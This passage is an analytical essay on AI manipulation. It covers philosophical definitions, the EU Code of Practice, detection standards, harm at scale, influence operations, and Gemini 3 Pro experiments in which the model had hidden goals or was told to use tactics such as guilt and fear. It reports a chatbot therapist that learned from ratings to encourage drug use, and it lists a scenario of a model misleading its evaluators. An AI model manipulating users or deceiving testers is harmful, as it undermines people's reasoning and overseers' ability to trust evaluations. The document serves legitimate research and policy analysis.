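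An open guilt trip is a good counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her how frightened her parents will be, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. The tactic can work even if it is obvious to her.

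In another of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She understands why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she starts to have doubts about not having children.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator has tried and failed to hide the tactic, which they would call attempted manipulation. That description fits a clumsy salesman but not Mike, who gets what he wants without hiding anything.

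Klenk also argues, without relying on examples, that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target spots it, even by luck. Whether Mike manipulates Janice would then depend on what she notices and not on what he does. Klenk adds that this could make victims partly responsible for failing to notice. That seems less convincing, because a burglary is still the burglar's fault even if the owner could have locked the door. Requiring only an attempt to hide the influence would solve the problem of luck, but Mike's behaviour would still not count as manipulation.

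In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a different reason for thinking that manipulation must be hidden. They argue that an influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Neither description fits Zaire. She doesn't accept the advertisers' influence, but they haven't coerced her, because they haven't taken away any of her options.

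### Manipulation as leading someone astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) explicitly rejects the idea that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation, because people can know that someone is tempting them and still give in. Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings, and defines manipulation as trying to move another person's lever away from its ideal setting. Ideally, beliefs are true and people attend to the relevant ones, desires match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions suit the situation.

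This explains how people can manipulate others with true statements. A charity can mislead donors without lying by not mentioning that most donations go on salaries and overheads. It also explains why some emotional appeals are acceptable. If you describe a famine vividly so that I give the victims' suffering the weight you think it deserves, you aren't manipulating me, because you are trying to make my emotional response more appropriate.

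The ideal settings are the ones the influencer believes are ideal. Noggle wants manipulation to work like lying, where someone who sincerely says something false is mistaken but isn't lying. It follows that a racist who stirs up racial fear he believes is warranted isn't manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this and condemns him for racism instead. The implication is harder to accept in a political campaign, where fanatics and cynics could send voters identical messages with identical effects, but only the cynics would be manipulating them.

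Nagging raises a different problem, because a teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone needn't cause any false belief or inappropriate emotion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his newer theory, which tries to cover such cases. The theory defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and giving in to pressure against your own better judgement is one kind of mistake. But a parent might reasonably decide that peace and quiet is worth the price of a phone, and the nagging would still seem manipulative even though nobody had made a mistake.

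The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who debates Noggle in a special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, doubts that any strict definition of manipulation can work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks cases are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble the clearest ones. In his view, hiding the influence makes a case more manipulative, but influence can be manipulative without being hidden.

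### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

In Klenk's own theory, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person any reason to do so. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but prefers "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

Suppose a meditation app sends its users reminders. Whether this is manipulation depends on why the designers chose the reminders, regardless of what users notice. The designers aren't manipulating anyone if they chose reminders because they help people see why meditating is worthwhile, but they are if they would have sent the reminders anyway to keep people using the app.

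This definition covers Mike and the baby-product advertisers, but it also covers much ordinary selling and the way many parents influence their toddlers. Klenk accepts this, because on this view manipulation isn't wrong in itself. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which influence to worry about.

A more difficult case is a salesperson who gives every customer a complete and honest comparison of products, but only because honesty sells best. By Klenk's definition, this salesperson is manipulating the customers. A chatbot trained to send whichever reply is most persuasive would likewise count as manipulative, even if its most persuasive replies were accurate and balanced.

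### Four campaign chatbots

Suppose a country is holding a referendum on raising the pension age, and the Yes campaign offers a chatbot to two million voters. One of them is Pavel, a 58-year-old roofer. The campaign could use any of these four versions:

- The guilt bot says openly that it works for the campaign. It keeps asking Pavel how he will face his daughter if he votes No. The campaign's staff don't think he has anything to feel guilty about, but they know that guilt works.
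- The disguised bot looks like an independent advice service. Everything it tells Pavel about pensions is true and relevant, and it leaves out nothing he needs.
- The selective bot also says that it works for the campaign. It tells Pavel, correctly, that the pension fund paid out more than it received last year. It doesn't mention that the fund's reserves could cover such a gap for 40 years.
- The frank bot explains that people tend to copy their neighbours, so it will keep mentioning how many people in Pavel's town are voting Yes. It does so, and he votes Yes for that reason. The staff don't consider it a good reason.

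The table shows whether each version counts as manipulation on the three accounts and whether it falls under the Code's entry.

| | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Klenk | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt bot | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Disguised bot | Unclear | Only about who is speaking | Depends why the campaign chose honest facts | Unclear |
| Selective bot | Yes, if the omission is hard to spot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
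| Frank bot | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The selective bot clearly distorts Pavel's beliefs. The guilt bot and the frank bot may not give him any false beliefs, so they fall under the Code's entry only if making someone reason badly counts as distortion. This seems to be the better reading, since the entry covers behaviour as well as beliefs.

The disguised bot is the hardest to classify. It hides its aim, but it doesn't obviously exploit a weakness, because trusting an independent adviser is usually sensible. Pavel ends up with accurate beliefs about pensions but is mistaken about who is advising him. The Code doesn't specify whether a false belief of that kind is enough to count as manipulation.

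The guilt bot and the frank bot seem at least as worrying as the disguised one, which suggests that hiddenness is a poor definition of manipulation, though it can still be a useful warning sign. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) similarly argues that more covert systems will manipulate more on average, but that covertness is sometimes misleading.

The definition of manipulation affects what researchers look for. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversations, defines manipulation as covert, and so does *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that discloses a chatbot's tactics. Researchers who applied these definitions strictly would have to exclude the guilt bot and the frank bot. Akbulut and colleagues instead define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, which could include both. The *International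 AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people without their "full awareness or understanding". This condition is easier to meet than covertness, since few people fully understand how guilt affects them.

### When nobody meant to manipulate

All three philosophical accounts refer to what someone intends or cares about. These accounts can be applied to campaign staff, but a model can learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. In the experiment with simulated users, a chatbot therapist learned from ratings to encourage drug use in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so.

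Carroll and colleagues propose describing such cases along four dimensions:

- incentives, or whether the system gets more reward in training if it changes people;
- intent, or whether it behaves as if it were planning how to achieve an objective;
- covertness, or how far people are unaware of the way it is trying to change them;
- harm, or whether the influence damages them.

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's action to whatever it affects, and from there to its reward. If a chatbot's reply changes the user's mood, and the mood changes the user's rating, the chatbot has an incentive to influence that mood. The diagram doesn't show whether the chatbot will act on the incentive. It can also miss other causes of manipulation, because a model may learn manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet conversations.

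Intent is harder to establish. Some of the definitions that Carroll and colleagues review depend on whether the system had alternatives and whether the chosen action was best according to its own picture of the world. Researchers can't easily extract that picture from a language model. A more practical approach is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts. If the chatbot switches to fear when Pavel says that guilt doesn't bother him, and does the same with thousands of other voters, its behaviour is probably not accidental.

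Including intent in the definition of manipulation is difficult because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, nobody has agreed how to measure a system's intent or how much of it should count. But without intent in the definition, a single random reply during training could qualify as manipulation if it happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded.

Later authors have tried to find a standard between human intention and pure accident. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* argues that a system can manipulate "purposefully", as the Act requires, if its behaviour shows a systematic pattern, even if it doesn't reason as a person would. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes asking whether the influence is "non-accidental". Either standard would count the chatbot therapist as manipulative, because it consistently treated two groups of users differently.

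The philosophical accounts are harder to adapt. Noggle judges an action from the influencer's point of view, partly so that the influencer can always tell whether it is manipulative. When a model does the influencing, there may be nobody with such a point of view. The staff didn't plan the manipulation, and it is unclear whether the model has any view about how guilty Pavel ought to feel. Deception benchmarks can estimate what a model treats as true, but no similar test shows which emotions it considers appropriate.

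Klenk suggests that most AI systems may be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because they don't understand what a reason is. If so, even a chatbot's honest reminder to take prescribed medicine could count as manipulation, which would make the term useless for identifying dangerous models.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further options. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, that machines can't manipulate at all, or that they do so only in a looser sense. We could also trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. The last option suits the Code best, because the Code gives duties to providers, not models. A provider that trained a chatbot on user ratings without checking how it treated vulnerable users would then be responsible for any manipulation the chatbot learned. It would also make sense to call the distortion "strategic"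 if the model adapted systematically to keep its influence.

### Who should be able to notice

The Code's phrase "cannot reasonably detect" leaves open whose ability counts. EU consumer law offers the closest model. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts usually consider how a sales practice would affect the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A judge can apply this standard without a survey because it is not a statistical average. In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions.

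Under the directive, when a trader targets a particular group, courts judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. They apply the same test when the trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would affect only a clearly identifiable group of people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

Suppose tests show that 70% of adults notice that the disguised bot favours one side, compared with 20% of people over 80 and 95% of political consultants. Its bias is detectable by the standard of the average adult, but if the campaign sends the bot mainly to people over 80, it is not detectable by the standard of the targeted group. Under an expert standard, almost any influence would count as detectable, and Zaire's case suggests that even experts can't always resist influence they notice.

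Personalisation makes all these standards harder to apply. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that tests based on a reasonable person fail when a company aims a message at one individual at a particular moment. If a chatbot writes to a man at midnight after he has argued with his daughter, only he sees the message. Researchers could show the conversation to other people, but those people would read it calmly and without his worries.

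EU rules on AI-generated content avoid this difficulty because everyone can look at the same picture. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the test is whether a reasonable viewer might take the content for something that could exist. For conversations, the nearest equivalent of that viewer would be an average member of the group whose shared trait the chatbot is responding to, such as people who feel guilty about their children. But if the model has found that trait by itself, the provider may not know that the group exists, and would have to look for groups of users who react unusually strongly.

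### How much effort is reasonable

Susser and colleagues' test, whether someone could "easily" become aware of an influence, is a sensible starting point. It seems fair to expect Pavel to read a label or ask the chatbot who pays for it, but not to send the same question to five chatbots every week and compare their answers.

The selective bot is a borderline case. Pavel could find the size of the pension fund's reserves in two minutes, but only if he knew that this was the missing fact. In the contest with expert debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and any of them might have left something out. A fair test would therefore measure how much effort it takes to find an omission without already knowing what is missing.

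The answer may also change as people get used to AI. If most adults learn to expect bias from chatbots, more influence will count as reasonably detectable. The same guilt bot might then attract less concern under the Code, even if it worked just as well. Bermúdez and colleagues note that knowing about a nudge doesn't necessarily make it ineffective, and in the experiments on housing and politics, a warning about AI persuasion removed only about half of its effect. Klenk worries that, under the hidden-influence view, governments will find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators.

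Familiarity could also make people notice less. Carroll and colleagues observe that technology tends to fade into the background, and people already let recommendation systems choose what they watch without thinking about it. A provider can't assume that either effect will outweigh the other, so it could repeat its tests with ordinary users whenever it updates its report to the AI Office, and measure separately how many people notice an influence and how many resist it.

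### Influence that leaves no complaint

Regulators often learn about bad practices from complaints, but people can't complain about an influence they can't detect. Asking them about it directly doesn't solve the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people may misunderstand how a system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. An expert might notice what users miss, but even a more skilled expert could miss some influences.

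Comparing groups avoids this problem, because nobody has to notice the influence as it happens. Psychologists already use this method to show that a stimulus is subliminal. Bermúdez and colleagues explain that people exposed to the stimulus say they didn't perceive it, but behave differently from people who weren't exposed to it.

Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen voters talk to the selective bot and another 10,000 talk to a neutral one. Afterwards, 54% of the first group and 50% of the second vote Yes, while 11% of each group suspect that their chatbot was biased. The selective bot has probably produced about 400 extra Yes votes without raising more suspicion than the neutral one. Nobody, including the voters themselves, could identify those 400 people.

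Companies can run such comparisons on a large scale. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. This slightly changed the emotions people expressed in their own posts, but a user who wrote something a little gloomier that week would have had no reason to suspect Facebook's influence.

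An outside researcher can run a similar experiment with paid volunteers, but only the provider can easily assign its real users to different versions of a chatbot. If the provider gives everyone the same version, there may be no suitable comparison group. The AI Office can demand existing results, but there are none if the provider never ran the experiment.

A comparison of votes, like a persuasion score, can't distinguish the selective bot from the disguised one. To do that, an investigator would have to read the conversations and find out what the voters believed afterwards about the pension fund's reserves.

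## When influence counts as harm, and at what scale

Manipulation can wrong people even when it fails to change their minds. Regulators usually want evidence of damage too, and with political opinions it is hard to say what the damage would be. Small effects on millions of people could decide a close vote, but there is no good evidence that AI persuasion has changed the result of a national election.

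### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by a manipulative method, which bypasses people's reasoning or exploits their biases. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the influence works.

Process harm and harmful outcomes can each occur without the other. If a chatbot tries to frighten a man into buying a burglar alarm, but he isn't frightened and doesn't buy one, there is process harm but no bad outcome. In one of the paper's examples, an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and the person develops an eating disorder, which is a bad outcome without process harm.

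The paper traces process harm to six mechanisms: building trust and rapport, seeming human, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and changing how choices appear. Some are more harmful than others. Personalisation does little harm by itself, since a good adviser would also tailor advice to the person, for example by reminding someone with a history of burnout to take a break. But it can make fearmongering more effective against an anxious person.

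### Whether a bad method is enough

El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The developer can't foresee every such case, but it can check whether the chatbot shames people. Reducing manipulation should also prevent some bad outcomes, because manipulated people tend to make worse choices.

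The paper adds that people agree more about whether manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are harmful. This point is less convincing, because the word "manipulation" already implies disapproval. People who agree that manipulation is wrong may still disagree about what counts as manipulation, as the philosophers do.

If process harm alone counts, even trivial influence could be condemned. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness and praise among the features that build trust, and they see some inherent risk of process harm in them because an AI has no feelings behind its friendly words. A chatbot that ends a recipe with "Your guests will love it!" might then be doing its user a tiny wrong. Adding up such wrongs across all users would mostly measure how popular the chatbot was. El-Sayed and colleagues can reply that manipulation is only a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning one that other considerations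 can outweigh, but it is hard to see how anyone could weigh those considerations without considering outcomes.

Process harm also depends on a contested idea of autonomy. Suppose Jakub asks a chatbot to embarrass him until he stops smoking. If autonomy means deciding by your own reasoning at every moment, the chatbot undermines it whenever shame, rather than reasoning, keeps him from smoking. If it means living by plans that you endorse on reflection, the chatbot is helping him. According to the paper, people willingly accept persuasion from coaches and weight-loss services, but the paper's definition of manipulation, which refers to "cognitive autonomy", doesn't settle which view is right. A regulator that relied on process harm alone would have to choose between the two views.

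### Harmed compared with what

Counting only outcome harm would avoid that choice, but then someone has to identify the damage. Suppose Nadia, who owns a small bakery, opposes raising the minimum wage before a referendum on it. She discusses the proposal with a chatbot for a few evenings, then votes in favour.

To measure a chatbot's effect on a voter, we need to know how she would have voted without it, which may differ from her view before she used it. She might have spent the time watching a campaigner's videos, which would have convinced her with worse arguments. The chatbot looks good compared with those videos, but perhaps not compared with leaflets from both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that an effect per conversation can't be translated into an effect on society until researchers know how often AI persuasion replaces other persuasion and how often it adds to it. A provider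 can't observe this before releasing the model.

Akbulut and colleagues count a change of belief or behaviour as an outcome harm if it goes against the person's self-interest, so someone also has to judge Nadia's interests. The higher wage would cost her €9,000 a year, but she may have come to think that her staff deserve it. Experts can often settle such questions in finance, where high fees leave most savers worse off whatever they believe, but there is no comparable standard in politics.

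No regulator in a democracy may call Nadia's Yes vote a harm, because the state would then be deciding which opinions citizens should hold. A regulator can object to some things without taking sides, such as a false figure for the wage increase or a campaign that poses as an independent adviser. It can also treat a lost vote as a harm, whichever side loses it. Most of these objections concern how the chatbot influenced her, so process harm seems the safer standard in politics, despite its problems.

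The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems requires significant harm. The European Partnership for Democracy thinks the ban could arguably cover systems that target voters with personalised messages, but that it would be very difficult to prove significant harm and a direct causal link.

### Whether the Code defines the risk by its outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that the AI Act and the Code of Practice define harmful manipulation "primarily via harmful outcomes". They quote Article 5 of the Act, which does define it that way. The Code's entry, however, mentions damage to democracy and fundamental rights only as something a model's capabilities "could" cause. A model that helped a campaign distort the beliefs of two million voters would therefore fit the entry even if the campaign lost.

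Their interpretation has more support outside the entry. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact, and the European Commission has described systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm", including disinformation at scale. The Code also lists characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, and most are about consequences, such as whether the damage is hard to reverse or sets off other risks. So the entry seems to identify the risk by the kind of influence involved, while the rest of the Code concerns how much damage that influence could do. On this reading, a provider can't dismiss manipulation just because nobody has found victims yet, but it needn't treat all flattery as a systemic risk.

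### Useful persuasion and free expression

Any limit on persuasion also affects people who use it well. Argyle and colleagues cite the view that democracy relies more on persuasion, and less on coercion, than other forms of government. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* mentions studies in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased concerns about the HPV vaccine and strengthened pro-climate attitudes. A rule against large persuasive effects would stop all of these. These examples mix facts with politics, since a false belief about a vaccine is a mistake whatever someone's politics, while a pro-climate attitude may include support for taxes that people can reasonably oppose.

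The Code lists freedom of expression and information among the areas where signatories must look for risks, so a provider should consider how its safeguards affect legitimate speech. It could make its model less persuasive by training it to refuse all political requests, but this would affect a tenants' group that needed help with a leaflet far more than a national party with speechwriters. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* warns that policies driven by fear of AI in elections could limit free expression.

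Narrower safeguards cost less. The accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments, for example, mainly weakened the arguments for the theories.

### How small effects add up

Akbulut and colleagues point out that minor harm to individuals could amount to large-scale harm to society. Suppose a country with 10 million adults is about to hold a referendum. A fifth of them use an assistant that slants its answers, the slant raises the share of those users who favour Yes by 1 percentage point, and half of the effect lasts until polling day:

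10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10,000

The assistant has changed the answers of 10,000 people, or 0.1% of all adults. If everyone voted, the gap between Yes and No would change by 20,000 votes, because each switch removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. A shift that size would decide only a very close referendum.

The example is invented, but its 20% and one-point figures resemble real ones. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five US voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. The estimated effect of the covert assistant in the basic income experiment was also one point, averaged over everyone who had it, so the 20% in the example should count all users, not just those who saw an argument.

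Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Net extra Yes answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 2% of adults use the assistant | 1,000 |
| 60% of adults use it | 30,000 |
| The effect is 21 points, as in one open conversation about basic income | 210,000 |
| Only 15% of the effect lasts | 3,000 |
| 1% of adults have an open conversation with a 21-point effect | 10,500 |
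| A rival assistant with equal reach and effect argues for No | 0 |
| The rival reaches a quarter as many people | 7,500 |

An open conversation with 1% of adults would change about as many answers as a quiet slant that reached 20%. A provider that measured only the effect per person would miss that the totals are similar. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same criticism of most research on digital persuasion.

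How much of the effect remains when people vote depends on timing. About 15% of the AI's effect on policy opinions remained five to ten months after the contest with expert persuaders. But a slant in the last week of a campaign has to last only a few days to affect the vote, and the result stands even after the opinions behind it have faded. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that even a short article or video clip can have an effect for up to a week.

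The size of the effect is the least certain figure. In the example, the plausible range for the covert assistant's effect in the basic income experiment would mean anything from 16,000 fewer Yes answers to 37,000 more. If opinion is evenly divided, a simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point effect. Few researchers could afford that, so an effect large enough to decide a close vote might be too small for most experiments to detect.

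With a rival assistant, the two kinds of harm add up differently. If the assistants reach different people, 10,000 switch to Yes and another 10,000 switch to No. The referendum result is the same as if neither assistant existed, so the outcome harm cancels out. But the process harm doubles, because twice as many people have received slanted answers. A regulator that looked only at results might find nothing wrong even if every assistant in the country manipulated its users.

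### Why sceptics expect little effect

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that fears about AI and elections ignore how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet an analysis of 40 earlier field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. A separate experiment removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no effect on their turnout or their opinions of the candidates.

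Simon and Altay attribute this to voters' long-standing loyalties, many of which form early in life, and to competition for voters' attention. False beliefs may also affect votes less than people assume. Fact-checks reliably correct misperceptions but barely change how people intend to vote, so a chatbot that misled someone about a candidate's record might not change that person's vote either.

Data on chatbot use seem to support the sceptics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Only about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

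This is a strong case against expecting AI to swing a presidential election, where voters know the parties and both sides campaign heavily. The case is weaker for a referendum on an unfamiliar subject. The Facebook and Instagram experiment removed all political advertisements, so it can't show what one side's advertisements would achieve if the other side didn't respond. A private conversation with a chatbot may be similarly one-sided, because nobody else may be there to present the opposing view.

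### What past campaigns may not show

Campaigns have to compete for attention, but well over a billion people already use AI, so even a tiny share of their conversations is a large number. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day and its users behaved like Claude's, about half a million of those conversations would be about elections or voting. People can also see political answers without starting a conversation. In the survey that Xinhua reports, about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

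A few companies control the most popular assistants, so one change to a model's instructions can affect millions of conversations. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. These claims were easy to notice. The basic income experiment suggests that a subtler attempt to influence users would be harder to notice but would also persuade few people.

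Outsiders may be able to slant the answers too. According to Xinhua, the left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks what models say about candidates and recommends ways to influence those answers. A group on the right studies which sources the models cite. Velez and colleagues didn't test biased sources, which they think could have larger effects than a hidden instruction.

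Another worry is that opinions could gradually converge. If the main AI assistants were trained on similar text and all leaned slightly the same way, their users might drift in that direction, with no opposing messages to cancel the effect. This could happen without anyone planning it, so it might not count as "strategic" under the Code.

There is little evidence on whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate. Weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no sign that the effect grew over time, but eight weeks is short for a process that might take years. Baum and colleagues concluded that testing whether repeated exposure to partisan media has a cumulative effect would require an unrealistic number of participants. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits. The paper's greater concern is that governments that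 control the development of AI could build their preferred narratives into it.

Simon is more worried about trust than about votes. If people believe that politicians use AI to meddle with elections, they may stop regarding the results as fair, even if the meddling is rare or doesn't work. A calculation of changed answers would miss this harm. Simon and Altay point out that exaggerated warnings about AI could add to this loss of trust.

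### The elections of 2024 and 2026

In the 2024 elections, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results that year, according to Tech Policy Press. The finding is weaker evidence about later elections, because far more people now use chatbots and the models are more persuasive.

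The 2026 US midterms involved much more AI. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a US group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua. The project thought the new figure was almost certainly too low. One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

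Campaigns are also increasingly using chatbots to talk to voters. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) warns that the chatbots may give false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. General chatbots seem better at resisting election falsehoods in text than in images. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, popular chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

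These figures and tests show what campaigns bought and what chatbots could produce, but these may have had little effect on how people voted. After the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) still considered the technology's effectiveness an open question in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*.

### Documented influence operations

Influence operations, in which a state or other group hides its role in a campaign to shape opinion, are the clearest examples of deliberate misuse. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two that had used ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that an Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used them to spread nearly 100 articles. Ahmed adds that the network aimed the articles at small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them.

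The Russian operation ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They seem to have produced much of its published research themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT for material such as fake leaked documents. Some of the activity also seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

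In both operations, the model mainly contributed easily produced text and false identities, not long persuasive conversations. This fits the prediction in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI will matter most by making propaganda easier to produce, although the paper predicts the biggest change for groups with fewer resources than Russia or Iran. A provider that tested only how much its model changes opinions in conversation would learn little about either operation. The number of articles also doesn't show how many readers believed them.

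A case from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the harm. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments claiming that new data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The subject is open to legitimate debate, and a reader who came to believe the claim might be right. The process harm is clearer, because the campaign hid who was behind the comments. OpenAI needs data centres, so it is poorly placed to judge whether the reader's new opinion is harmful.

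## How a model is tested for harmful manipulation

In experiments with 10,101 people, Google's Gemini 3 Pro changed minds about politics and investments more often than one-sided information cards did. When instructed to use manipulative tactics, the model used them far more often but usually wasn't more effective. Google concluded that the model was not close to the level it considers dangerous. Other developers set different levels or publish none, and there is little evidence that safeguards against manipulation work.

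### Choosing a scenario

Under the Code, providers write their own risk scenarios. On 27 March 2026, its signatories discussed how to write them with the AI Office at a meeting of their joint Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that they also discussed forecasting when models might reach more dangerous capabilities. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, presented manipulation scenarios grouped by the context in which people encounter the influence. The table lists these five contexts with invented examples.

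| Context | Example | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A company's own assistant favours one party | Users' views after many conversations |
| Third-party application | A broker's app secretly promotes a risky fund | Customers' choices when the model has that hidden goal |
| Agent | An agent that sorts a minister's email hides one side's messages | Decisions by people who rely on the agent's work |
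| Disseminated content | A propagandist generates thousands of posts | The effect on readers who never talk to the model |
| Evaluator | A model convinces its testers that it is harmless | Whether the testers reach the wrong conclusion |

A test that works well in one context may be useless in another. A model that is unpersuasive in conversation could still write thousands of posts usable for manipulation, and a model that behaves well as the provider's own chatbot might not under someone else's instructions.

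Suppose a provider assesses the scenario with the broker, whose app has 400,000 customers. The broker secretly instructs the model to promote the risky fund because the fund pays the broker high fees. To test for manipulation, the provider needs to give the model that instruction and watch real people choose between funds. It would learn little by asking its ordinary chatbot for investment advice.

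### An experiment with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested something very similar. They ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the finance experiments, participants believed they were trying out a new investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one, then learned more about the funds and divided the money again.

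The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of learning about the funds:

- Some read information cards that praised one fund and criticised the other.
- Some had a conversation of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- Some had a similar conversation, but the model's instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

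Afterwards, participants could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. They believed the bonus might double or halve, depending on how the strategy would have performed in the past. They could also ask to see a financial adviser.

The other experiments worked in much the same way. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional, as participants learned at the end.

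| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

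The rows about changed preferences include only people who started on the other side. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale counted as having changed sides, so some of these changes may be very small.

The model had its largest effect in finance. In policy, it changed more opinions and gained more signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version told to manipulate changed more preferences than the cards did.

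The weak result in health doesn't necessarily mean people are hard to manipulate about their health. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were more persuasive than the cards in the other experiments. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. A supplement seller who wrote better instructions might get a different result.

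### What the manipulation added

The comparison with cards can't show that the model manipulated anyone, because a conversation may simply have helped people understand the funds. The researchers acknowledge this and call their measure "persuasive efficacy", since it includes the effect of honest arguments.

Comparing the two versions of the chatbot is more informative, because both had the same hidden goal. The researchers made 12 such comparisons, four for each subject, and found a clear difference in only three. The version told to manipulate strengthened more existing preferences in finance and health, and changed more preferences in health. It had no clear advantage in getting people to act, such as by signing, donating or investing.

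The researchers also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations:

- appealing to fear, often by exaggerating a danger;
- appealing to guilt;
- blaming or disparaging an outside group;
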